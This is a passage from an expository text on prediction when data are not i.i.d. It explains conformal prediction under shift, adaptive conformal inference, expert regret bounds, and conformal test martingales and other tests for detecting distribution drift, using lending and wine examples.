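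The 90% coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose a lender forecasts a range for how much each borrower will repay, and the range contains the actual amount for 95% of salaried borrowers but only 70% of the self-employed. Overall coverage is 90% when 80% of borrowers are salaried, but it falls to 82.5% if only half are.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) repairs this with importance weights. Each past error counts in proportion to w(xᵢ). The error on the new case is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and gives it the weight w(x). According to *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025), past error i then has the share

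pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / ( Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x) ),

and q is the smallest value for which the errors up to q have a total share of at least 90%. Suppose there are 400 past errors with an average weight of 1, and the new applicant belongs to a type that has become 50 times as common. The infinite error then has a share of 50/450, or 11%. No finite range reaches 90%, so the method returns every possible answer.

### When exchangeability fails in an unknown way

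A user who does not know the ratio, or suspects that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed too, can use a method from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. It also weights past errors, but the user fixes the weights in advance, usually giving recent cases more. Let w̃ᵢ be the weight of case i divided by the total of all weights, with the new case counted as 1. For any data whatsoever,

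coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,

where 1 − α is the target coverage. The distance dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the errors changes if case i and the new case trade places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, trading places changes nothing and every dᵢ is zero. If they are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

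Suppose the data are independent and their distribution changes by at most 0.0001 per step. With equal weights on 10,000 cases, the average case is about 5,000 steps old and the penalty can reach 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Weights that shrink by 1% per step limit the penalty to 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or 2 points, so coverage is at least 88%. But these weights reduce the effective sample size to about 200, which makes the ranges less stable and often wider. If the distribution instead changed suddenly k steps ago, the penalty with these weights is at most 0.99^k, or 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

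The bound on lost coverage can be small even when the dataset as a whole is far from exchangeable. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 0.51 at even steps and 0.49 at odd ones. The pattern is unmistakable in a long enough record, but swapping any two cases is almost undetectable, so coverage falls by at most 4 percentage points even with equal weights. Shifts in features that the model ignores may also do no harm, because dᵢ compares errors rather than raw data.

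Barber and colleagues tested the method on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states in the late 1990s, aiming for 90% coverage. The standard method covered 85.2% of cases and the weighted one 89.0%. A regression that also favoured recent data raised coverage to 89.3% and gave narrower ranges than the standard method. When they shuffled the records, the standard method covered 89.9%, which illustrates Shafer's point that shuffling hides the problem. They also predicted the change in Democratic votes in the 2020 US election, using counties in the Eastern time zone to predict all the others, and the standard method covered only 74.3%.

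The user still has to judge in advance which past cases resemble the new one. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if none do, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. Conformal test martingales can detect that exchangeability has failed, but it is still unknown whether any method can determine from the data that coverage will hold. Some other conformal methods for time series assume mixing instead.

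### Adjusting coverage as answers arrive

If the true answer arrives after each prediction, a forecaster can correct the coverage along the way. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keeps a target error rate α but constructs each range with an adjustable rate αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last range missed the true answer and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.1 and a step γ of 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which tends to widen the next range, and each success raises it by 0.001. For every possible sequence of data,

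| average error rate over T rounds − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT).

If α₁ is 0.1, the error rate over 10,000 rounds is within 0.91/100, or about 0.009, of the target.

The bound holds because αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When αₜ is below 0, the method gives a range that contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises. When αₜ is above 1, the range is empty, so the method must miss and αₜ falls. The total change in αₜ over T updates is γ times the sum of (α − errₜ). Since this change is limited, dividing by γT gives the bound.

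The guarantee excludes very little. A method that gave an unlimited range on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would have exactly 90% coverage. Adaptive conformal inference can also fail for long stretches. As an extreme example, suppose αₜ starts at 0 and, for 1,000 days, each of a utility's forecast errors is smaller than all earlier ones. Every range succeeds and αₜ climbs to 1. Then a crisis begins in which each error is larger than all earlier ones. Every range misses for about 111 days, until αₜ falls below 0. Coverage is zero during those 111 days but 90% over the whole period.

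A milder version of this can occur with real data. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of share prices and measured coverage over two-year windows. When they measured errors relative to the predicted volatility, coverage differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce. This was true of shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the version with a fixed αₜ failed. When they measured errors in absolute terms, two-year coverage swung much further from 90%, although the long-run guarantee was the same. A larger step reduces these swings somewhat but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

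Gibbs and Candès also proved that coverage at individual steps is close to the target on average, but only under a model in which the distribution shifts slowly. Without that assumption, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over the stream, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than ordinary coverage. The update also requires learning the true outcome soon after each prediction, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan defaults.

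### Competing with the best of N experts

Online learning gives a similar long-run guarantee for losses. Suppose a learner can consult N experts, such as 1,000 scorecards, and sees all their losses, each between 0 and 1, after every round. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. A standard method, exponential weights, picks an expert at random in each round, with probability proportional to e^(−η × the expert's total loss so far). Its expected regret is at most

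√( T ln N / 2 )

on any sequence, as long as the losses in a round do not depend on the learner's random pick in that round. The proof works as follows.

1. Let W be the sum of the N weights e^(−η × total loss). At the start W equals N.
2. Each round multiplies W by the average of e^(−η × loss) over the learner's random pick. By Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8).
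3. After T rounds, W is therefore at most N × e^(−η × the learner's expected total loss + Tη²/8).
4. W is also at least the best expert's own weight, e^(−η × the best total loss). Comparing the two limits shows that the expected regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, which is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T).

With 1,000 scorecards and 10,000 loans, the bound is 186 errors, or 0.019 per loan. The finite-class bound for i.i.d. data gave a margin of 0.023 for the same numbers, and the two formulas are almost identical. Both proofs use Hoeffding's lemma, but here it applies to the learner's random choice of scorecard, so the data need not be random.

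A learner with low regret can still have a high loss, because regret only measures its loss relative to that of the best expert. If the labels alternate between 0 and 1, and the only experts are "always 0" and "always 1", each expert is wrong half the time, and so is a learner with zero regret. If the best of 1,000 scorecards is wrong on 40% of loans, the learner can be wrong on almost 42% and still meet the guarantee.

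The bound grows slowly as experts are added, since N is inside a logarithm. A million experts instead of a thousand would raise it only from 186 to 263. The learner could therefore include rules that depend on the date, as prospective learning does, and an expert that alternates between 0 and 1 would solve the example above. But someone has to think of the right rule beforehand. The learner can't include every conceivable rule, because even the class of real-valued cutoffs is too rich for any regret guarantee of this kind.

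Regret also covers only the rounds already played, in which the predictor may change from round to round. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, distinguish this from the error of one trained model on new data. A regret bound leads to a bound on future risk if the data are i.i.d., so a guarantee about the next case requires that assumption again.

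### Counting finite populations

Some theorists would go further and stop describing data as draws from a probability distribution. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, argue that no true distribution exists in the social settings where lenders and courts use predictions. Suppose only three borrowers in a population of millions have a certain favourable profile, including a very high income, and two of them default. If the true distribution is the one in the population, the true default probability for this profile is two thirds. But that probability would change with the next such borrower, or if the analyst counted 20 years of loans instead of 10. A lender would not want to learn this number anyway, because it needs a rule that works well on average for a particular group of people.

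Höltgen and Williamson therefore start with a finite population of l + k cases, of which l serve for training. They count the possible training sets for which some predictor's error rate on the other k cases differs from its training error by more than ε. For a class of VC dimension d and k ≥ l > 2/ε, the share of such training sets is less than

9 × (2l)^d / d! × e^(−ε²l/4).

For the earlier scorecards with d = 11, a million training loans and at least a million others, the two error rates differ by more than 0.025 for even one scorecard in fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible training sets.

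This result concerns error rates that someone could eventually count, so it needs no hypothetical distribution. The framework also makes the sampling process explicit, since Meng's identity applies directly to prediction errors in a finite population. Höltgen and Williamson cite a study in which models with nearly equal accuracy gave the same person risks that commonly differed by 20 to 40 percentage points. If each person had a true risk, more data might show which model was right. Without true risks, the developers have to justify their choice of model in some other way.

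The theorem counts training sets without assigning them probabilities. To turn the share into a probability, one has to assume that every training set was equally likely, which is a form of exchangeability. A lender, however, trains on all the loans up to a certain date, and the rare exceptions include splits that put the calm years in the training set and the recession in the future. Höltgen and Williamson still consider data-generating distributions a useful idealisation for stable systems such as gambling devices.

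### Adding probability at the end

Raginsky and Recht object that nobody can verify the i.i.d. assumption, even in principle. They begin with two fixed datasets, one old and one new, and look for inequalities of the form

loss on new data ≤ loss on old data + dissimilarity between the two datasets.

In their simplest case, the model fits every old case exactly and, among all functions that do so, has the smallest norm, a measure of complexity. Its mean squared error on the new data is at most

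D² × ( ‖f_both‖² − ‖f_old‖² ),

where f_old is the model and f_both is the smallest-norm function that fits both datasets. D measures how much a function of norm 1 can vary on the new inputs if it is zero on all the old ones.

For example, suppose the prediction is a weighted sum of two features and the norm is the length of the weight vector. The only old case has features (1, 0) and outcome 2, so the model has weights (2, 0). If the new case has features (0, 1) and outcome 3, fitting both cases takes weights (2, 3). The squared norm rises from 4 to 13, D is 1, and the bound is 9. The model predicts 0 instead of 3, so its squared error is 9, which equals the bound. If the new case instead has features (1, 0.1) and outcome 2.3, the weights (2, 3) again fit both cases, but D is 0.1, and both the bound and the squared error fall to 0.09. The underlying rule is the same, but the squared error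 is a hundred times smaller because the new input is close to the old one.

A second inequality bounds the leave-one-out error of classifiers that separate two groups of cases with the widest possible margin. Each of the n cases is left out in turn, and a classifier trained on the rest is tested on it. If every input has length at most R and the margin on the full dataset is m, the share of errors is at most R²/(m²n). With R = 1, m = 0.1 and n = 10,000, that is 1%. This holds for any dataset that such a classifier can separate, even if the cases depend on one another or drift. The analyst needs probability only to draw conclusions about a future case. If the data are i.i.d., the left-out cases can stand in for future ones, and the resulting bound on the chance of error matches the best that any method can achieve.

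Postponing the i.i.d. assumption therefore does not reduce accuracy here, and it shows which part of the result depends on the assumption. Raginsky and Recht mention that proofs of bounds based on Rademacher complexity do not allow this, because the definition of Rademacher complexity already involves random draws.

The dissimilarity term also depends on the outcomes of the new cases, through the norm of f_both, so a lender could calculate the bound for next year's loans only after those loans had been repaid or had defaulted. Raginsky and Recht accept that any claim about new data requires an assumption about how those data relate to the old. A lender using their inequality would have to assume that the dissimilarity will be small, but a recession could make it large no matter how many past loans the lender had data on.

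## How can a failure of the i.i.d. assumption be detected?

Nobody can verify the i.i.d. assumption, as Raginsky and Recht object, but data can provide evidence against it. If loans are i.i.d., their order carries no information, so a pattern in the order is evidence that they are not. A lender has to look for such patterns continually, in data with many features, without raising too many false alarms. One method for this, the conformal test martingale, treats the search as a betting game.

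### Betting against exchangeability

Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, describes the game. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new observation:

1. Score how unusual every observation so far is, including the new one. The score could be the error of a model's prediction or the distance to the most similar other case.
2. Turn the new score into a p-value, which is the share of all these observations that are at least as unusual as the new one. The most unusual of 100 loans gets a p-value of 0.01.
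3. Multiply the capital by f(p), where f is a betting function chosen before p is known. Its average over the interval from 0 to 1 must be 1.

If the data are exchangeable, the new observation is equally likely to have any rank, as in conformal prediction. With ties broken at random, the p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Since f averages 1, no bet makes a profit on average, and the capital is a martingale.

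*Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) describes a family of bets that includes f(p) = 0.5/√p. This bet makes money when small p-values are too common. P-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04 multiply the capital by 5, 2.5, 5 and 2.5, a total factor of about 156. Any p-value above 0.25 loses money, and a p-value of 1 halves the capital.

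By Ville's inequality, the capital of a gambler betting on exchangeable data has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The four p-values above are therefore enough to reject exchangeability at the 1% level, with 56 units of capital more than needed. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) caps the payout at the threshold and uses the excess to raise the other payouts, so the alarm never comes later and sometimes comes earlier.

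The 1% limit holds even if the lender checks the capital after every loan for decades. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test, designed for a fixed sample, will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it on an endless stream. A lender that ran a separate 5% test on each week's loans would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

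Vovk applied a more elaborate bet to 9,298 handwritten digits from American zip codes. With the digits in their original order, the capital reached 4.7 × 10^18. After shuffling, it ended at 0.014. This standard collection of digits clearly violates the i.i.d. assumption, although Harman and Kulkarni had named reading zip codes as a task that fits the i.i.d. theory.

The bet 0.5/√p increases capital over time only when small p-values are too common. Fedorova and her co-authors therefore estimate the distribution of past p-values and use the estimated density as the next bet. They proved that if the distribution of p-values stabilizes, capital eventually grows at least as fast with their method as with any fixed bet. This advantage may take time to appear. On the zip-code digits, their method reached 3.9 × 10^8, while a mixture of bets on small p-values reached 2.0 × 10^10. On a set of satellite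 data, however, they needed the more flexible method.

### Deciding when to retrain

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) used such bets to decide when a model needs retraining. Their data were chemical measurements and quality scores for 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red. Their gambler moved between betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting.

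One demonstration used three monitors, each comparing new wines with a different third of the white wines in the training set. The monitors' capital rose to about 10^70 when the new wines were red, but fell when they were white. If the model is retrained as soon as any monitor's capital reaches 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 3%. Waiting until two monitors have reached 100 lowers this limit to 1.5%.

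They then repeated the switch 1,000 times, each time with 1,000 white wines for training and 1,000 for comparison, followed by 1,000 red wines. The table shows the median number of red wines before the capital reached 100.

| Model | Score uses the error with its sign | Score uses only the size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
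| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

The choice of score thus matters a great deal. With support vector regression and unsigned errors, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm. The sign probably helps because the models tend to err in one direction on red wines. The neural network, whose accuracy suffered most from the switch, also gave the fastest alarms. A score that measured only the distance to the nearest training wine was faster still, with a median of 29, but it responds to any new kind of wine, even one whose quality the model predicts well.

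The choice of bet matters less here. Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, added bets on the spread of the p-values to the usual bets on their average. In a similar experiment, this reduced the median detection delay from 165 wines to 141 at a threshold of one million, but only from 86 to 83 at a threshold of 100. A random forest's average error was 0.49 quality points on white wines and 0.81 on red, so each wine that passes before detection gets a noticeably worse prediction.

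### Changes that come late

A gambler who keeps betting on exchangeable data loses almost everything. With the bet 0.5/√p, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per observation, so after 8,000 observations it is around 10^(−671). If the data then change so that every p-value is 1/16, the capital doubles with each observation, but the gambler still needs more than 2,200 observations to bring it to 100.

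An older remedy, CUSUM, compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value instead of with 1. If the alarm goes off when the ratio of the two reaches c, the average time to a false alarm is at least c observations. This guarantee is weaker, because a false alarm may be certain to happen eventually.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) proved in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a standard martingale's delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their solution divides the starting capital among many gamblers, with a new one starting to bet at each observation. The gambler who starts just after the change has not yet lost anything, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In one simulation, the alarm sounded up to about 350 times sooner.

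Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) use the same idea in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*. They divide the capital so that the gambler who begins after 8,000 observations receives about a millionth of it. In the example above, that gambler would reach 100 after about 27 observations. In an experiment where 8,000 clean photographs preceded corrupted ones, their method raised the alarm after a median of 51 corrupted images, compared with 245 for an earlier method. They also proved that any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must have the logarithmic delay.

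Their method also keeps the comparison set fixed. In the standard version, each new observation joins the set, so after 1,000 white and 1,000 red wines, half the set is red and another red wine looks ordinary. In some runs, Vovk and his co-authors saw the capital stop growing for this reason.

A fixed set avoids that problem, but it is a random sample, so the gambler has to allow for its sampling error. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, the allowance in the simplest version is 0.043. A shift that moves the average p-value from 0.50 to 0.53 is smaller than that, so the bets lose money on average, however long the monitor runs. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replaced the allowance with an exact calculation and got better detection. But they also proved that the number of reference cases limits how well any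 method that works for all distributions can detect a shift.

### Simpler checks

A lender can also look directly for dependence by computing the correlation between each of a model's errors and the next, called the autocorrelation. For 10,000 independent errors from one distribution, the autocorrelation will lie between −0.02 and 0.02 about 95% of the time. Vovk applied a related test, which compares successive scores, to the zip-code digits. If the data were exchangeable, the probability of a result this extreme would be only 2.7 × 10^(−11).

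Autocorrelation can miss nonlinear dependence. Daily changes in share prices, for example, may be nearly uncorrelated even though large changes tend to follow large ones. An analyst can find this pattern by computing the autocorrelation of the squared errors. Autocorrelation can also appear without dependence. If a scorecard's errors are independent but the error rate rises from 10% in the first half of the file to 30% in the second, the autocorrelation is about 0.06, three times the limit for 10,000 loans.

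An analyst can look for a change in the inputs with a two-sample test, which checks whether old and new cases could come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of a single feature. Testing 32 features separately requires a stricter significance threshold for each, 0.05/32 or about 0.0016, to keep the overall rate of false alarms below 5%. These separate tests miss changes in how features are related. For example, high incomes could go with low debts in the old cases and with high debts in the new ones, even though the distributions of income and debt each stay the same.

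A domain classifier can find combinations of features that distinguish new cases from old ones. The analyst trains a model to tell the two groups apart and tests it on cases held out from both. If the held-out set has 500 of each and the model classifies 540 of the 1,000 correctly, chance alone would produce a result that good in less than 1% of tests. In experiments with images, Rabanser and colleagues got the best results by running two-sample tests on the outputs of a model already trained for the prediction task. This reduces thousands of pixels to a few numbers, but the tests miss any shift that doesn't change the distribution of those numbers.

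All these tests assume that the cases within each sample are independent. A thousand readings from the temperature series with φ = 0.99 estimate the mean only about as precisely as five independent readings would. A test that treats all thousand as independent will usually report a difference between this week's readings and last month's, even though the series is stationary. Conformal test martingales can also raise an alarm on such a series, because a stationary series need not be exchangeable. An alarm from either method may therefore mean drift, dependence or both.

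Drift detectors that use labels track the error rate. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes these methods as fast and accurate, but notes that many need a label for every case, which is unrealistic for fast data streams. A higher error rate also does not show what caused it. Oda (2026) found in *What Changed?* that popular detectors of this kind classify every alarm as a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, even when only the inputs have shifted, as when more self-employed people apply for loans.

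### Test splits and data leakage

Another check is to compare a model's error on a random split, where test cases come from the same periods as training cases, with its error on a time-ordered split, where all test cases come later. If the error is much higher on the time-ordered split, dependence or drift is probably making the random split understate the error on later data.

Dependence alone can make the difference very large. Suppose a model of the temperature series predicts each reading by copying the training reading nearest in time. With a random split, most test readings are a minute away from a training reading. Readings a minute apart have a correlation of 0.99, so the expected squared error is 2(1 − 0.99) = 0.02 times the variance of the series. If the test period begins long after training ends, the expected squared error is twice the variance, a hundred times as large. Always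 predicting the long-run average would halve that error.

Blocked validation reduces this problem while still using test cases from the whole record. The analyst holds out stretches of time and discards the readings on either side. In this series, a gap of 500 minutes lowers the correlation across the boundary to less than 0.01. For data on people, the analyst keeps all records of a person or household on the same side of the split. However, blocked validation does not test for drift, because some training blocks come after the test block.

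A single time-ordered split may not reveal much about drift either. In the earlier two-state economy, a calm month has a 78% chance of being followed by 12 more calm months. A lender that tests its model on those 12 months will see no loss of accuracy and learn nothing about recessions. Temporal drift matrices, which repeat the test for every cutoff, are less likely to miss the drift, provided the record contains a recession.

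Duplicates can make a model's measured error rate too low. Suppose every loan appears twice in a file by mistake, and the lender puts a random 80% of the entries in the training set. About 80% of the test entries then have a copy in the training set. A model that memorises its training cases but gets 20% of new ones wrong will have a measured error rate of only 4%. Tests of exchangeability can't reliably reveal the mistake, because the shuffled file is exchangeable. The lender has to search for copies before splitting the data, or compare the error rates of test cases with and without a close match in the training set. A time-ordered split helps only if the copies have similar dates, and websites may repost an article years later.

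Duplicates are one form of data leakage, in which a model uses information that would not be available for real predictions. A loan file might, for example, record how many reminder letters each borrower received. Borrowers get these letters only after missing a payment, so the number predicts default very well but is always zero when someone applies. Neither kind of split reveals this error, because the number is just as informative for later loans in the file. To find it, the lender has to check when each feature was recorded.

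### Undetectable and harmless changes

Data can fail to be exchangeable without raising an alarm, because the gambler may have bet on the wrong pattern. Szabadváry constructed an extreme case in *Conformal Blindness* (2026). The input x and the outcome y both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the best prediction of y is x/2. The score is the probability density of y given x. When both averages jumped to 2, predictions became too low by 1 on average, and the capital passed 10^255. When the average of x jumped to 20 and that of y to 10, the old and new data formed two completely separate clusters, but the capital kept falling. The rule x/2 still held, so the p-values stayed uniform and the predictions stayed as accurate as before. The missed shift therefore did no harm. A score based on the distance from the old averages would have detected it.

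Even a perfect test of exchangeability could not establish that data are i.i.d. By de Finetti's theorem, a single infinite exchangeable sequence looks like independent draws from one distribution. In the example of the failing employer, if everyone in the file repaid, no test on that file can show whether defaults are impossible or a coin toss happened to save the firm. The lender would need files from several employers to distinguish the two cases.

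When a sequence is finite, a test can sometimes distinguish exchangeable data from i.i.d. data. Vovk gives the example of a sequence with exactly as many ones as zeros. If someone shuffles 5,000 of each, the result is exchangeable, but i.i.d. draws would produce an exact tie at most 0.8% of the time. An analyst who had planned to check for a tie could therefore reject the i.i.d. assumption, though real data rarely contain such a clear pattern.

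Without labels, no method can detect a change in the relation between x and y if the distribution of x stays the same, because the distribution of any statistic calculated from x alone also stays the same (*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, 2026). *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) tested this by swapping two easily confused labels in a region containing 22% of a dataset. Monitors of the inputs did not detect the change, while a method that used the labels detected it at nine standard errors.

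Even with labels, a monitor that uses them only to calculate the loss can miss a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) cites a proof that no detector based on a model's loss alone can find every such change. Suppose a lender uses the rule "nobody defaults", and the defaulters change from young borrowers to old ones while the default rate stays at 20%. The relation between age and default has reversed, but the rule's error rate is still 20%.

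To check whether the relation between features and outcomes has changed, the lender can train two classifiers to tell old loans from new ones, one using only the features and the other using both features and outcomes. If the relation has not changed, the outcomes add no information about a loan's date once the features are known. If the classifier with outcomes does better, that is therefore evidence that the relation has changed. Oda's monitor, which also separates the two kinds of change, made no errors in 40 runs, mostly on artificial data. With so few runs, its true error rate could still be as high as 9%.

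Many detectable shifts, such as a change in which web browser applicants use, do no harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore tests whether the risk has risen by more than a tolerance that the user chooses. The method raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the current risk exceeds an upper limit on the old risk by more than the tolerance. The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so the user can check it after every outcome. It requires the new data to be independent, but not identically distributed.

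Suppose a scorecard erred on 14% of 10,000 past loans and the lender tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper limit on the old risk at 15.4%, so the alarm goes off when the lower limit on the current risk passes 20.4%. If the error rate rises to 18%, the alarm will probably never go off. If it rises to 25%, the lender needs roughly 900 new outcomes to trigger the alarm, and somewhat more if it checks continuously.

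When few true labels are available, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines them with many labels predicted by a model. Methods that use only predicted labels can also limit false alarms, but they must assume that the deployed model's probabilities are well calibrated, and a harmful shift may break that assumption.
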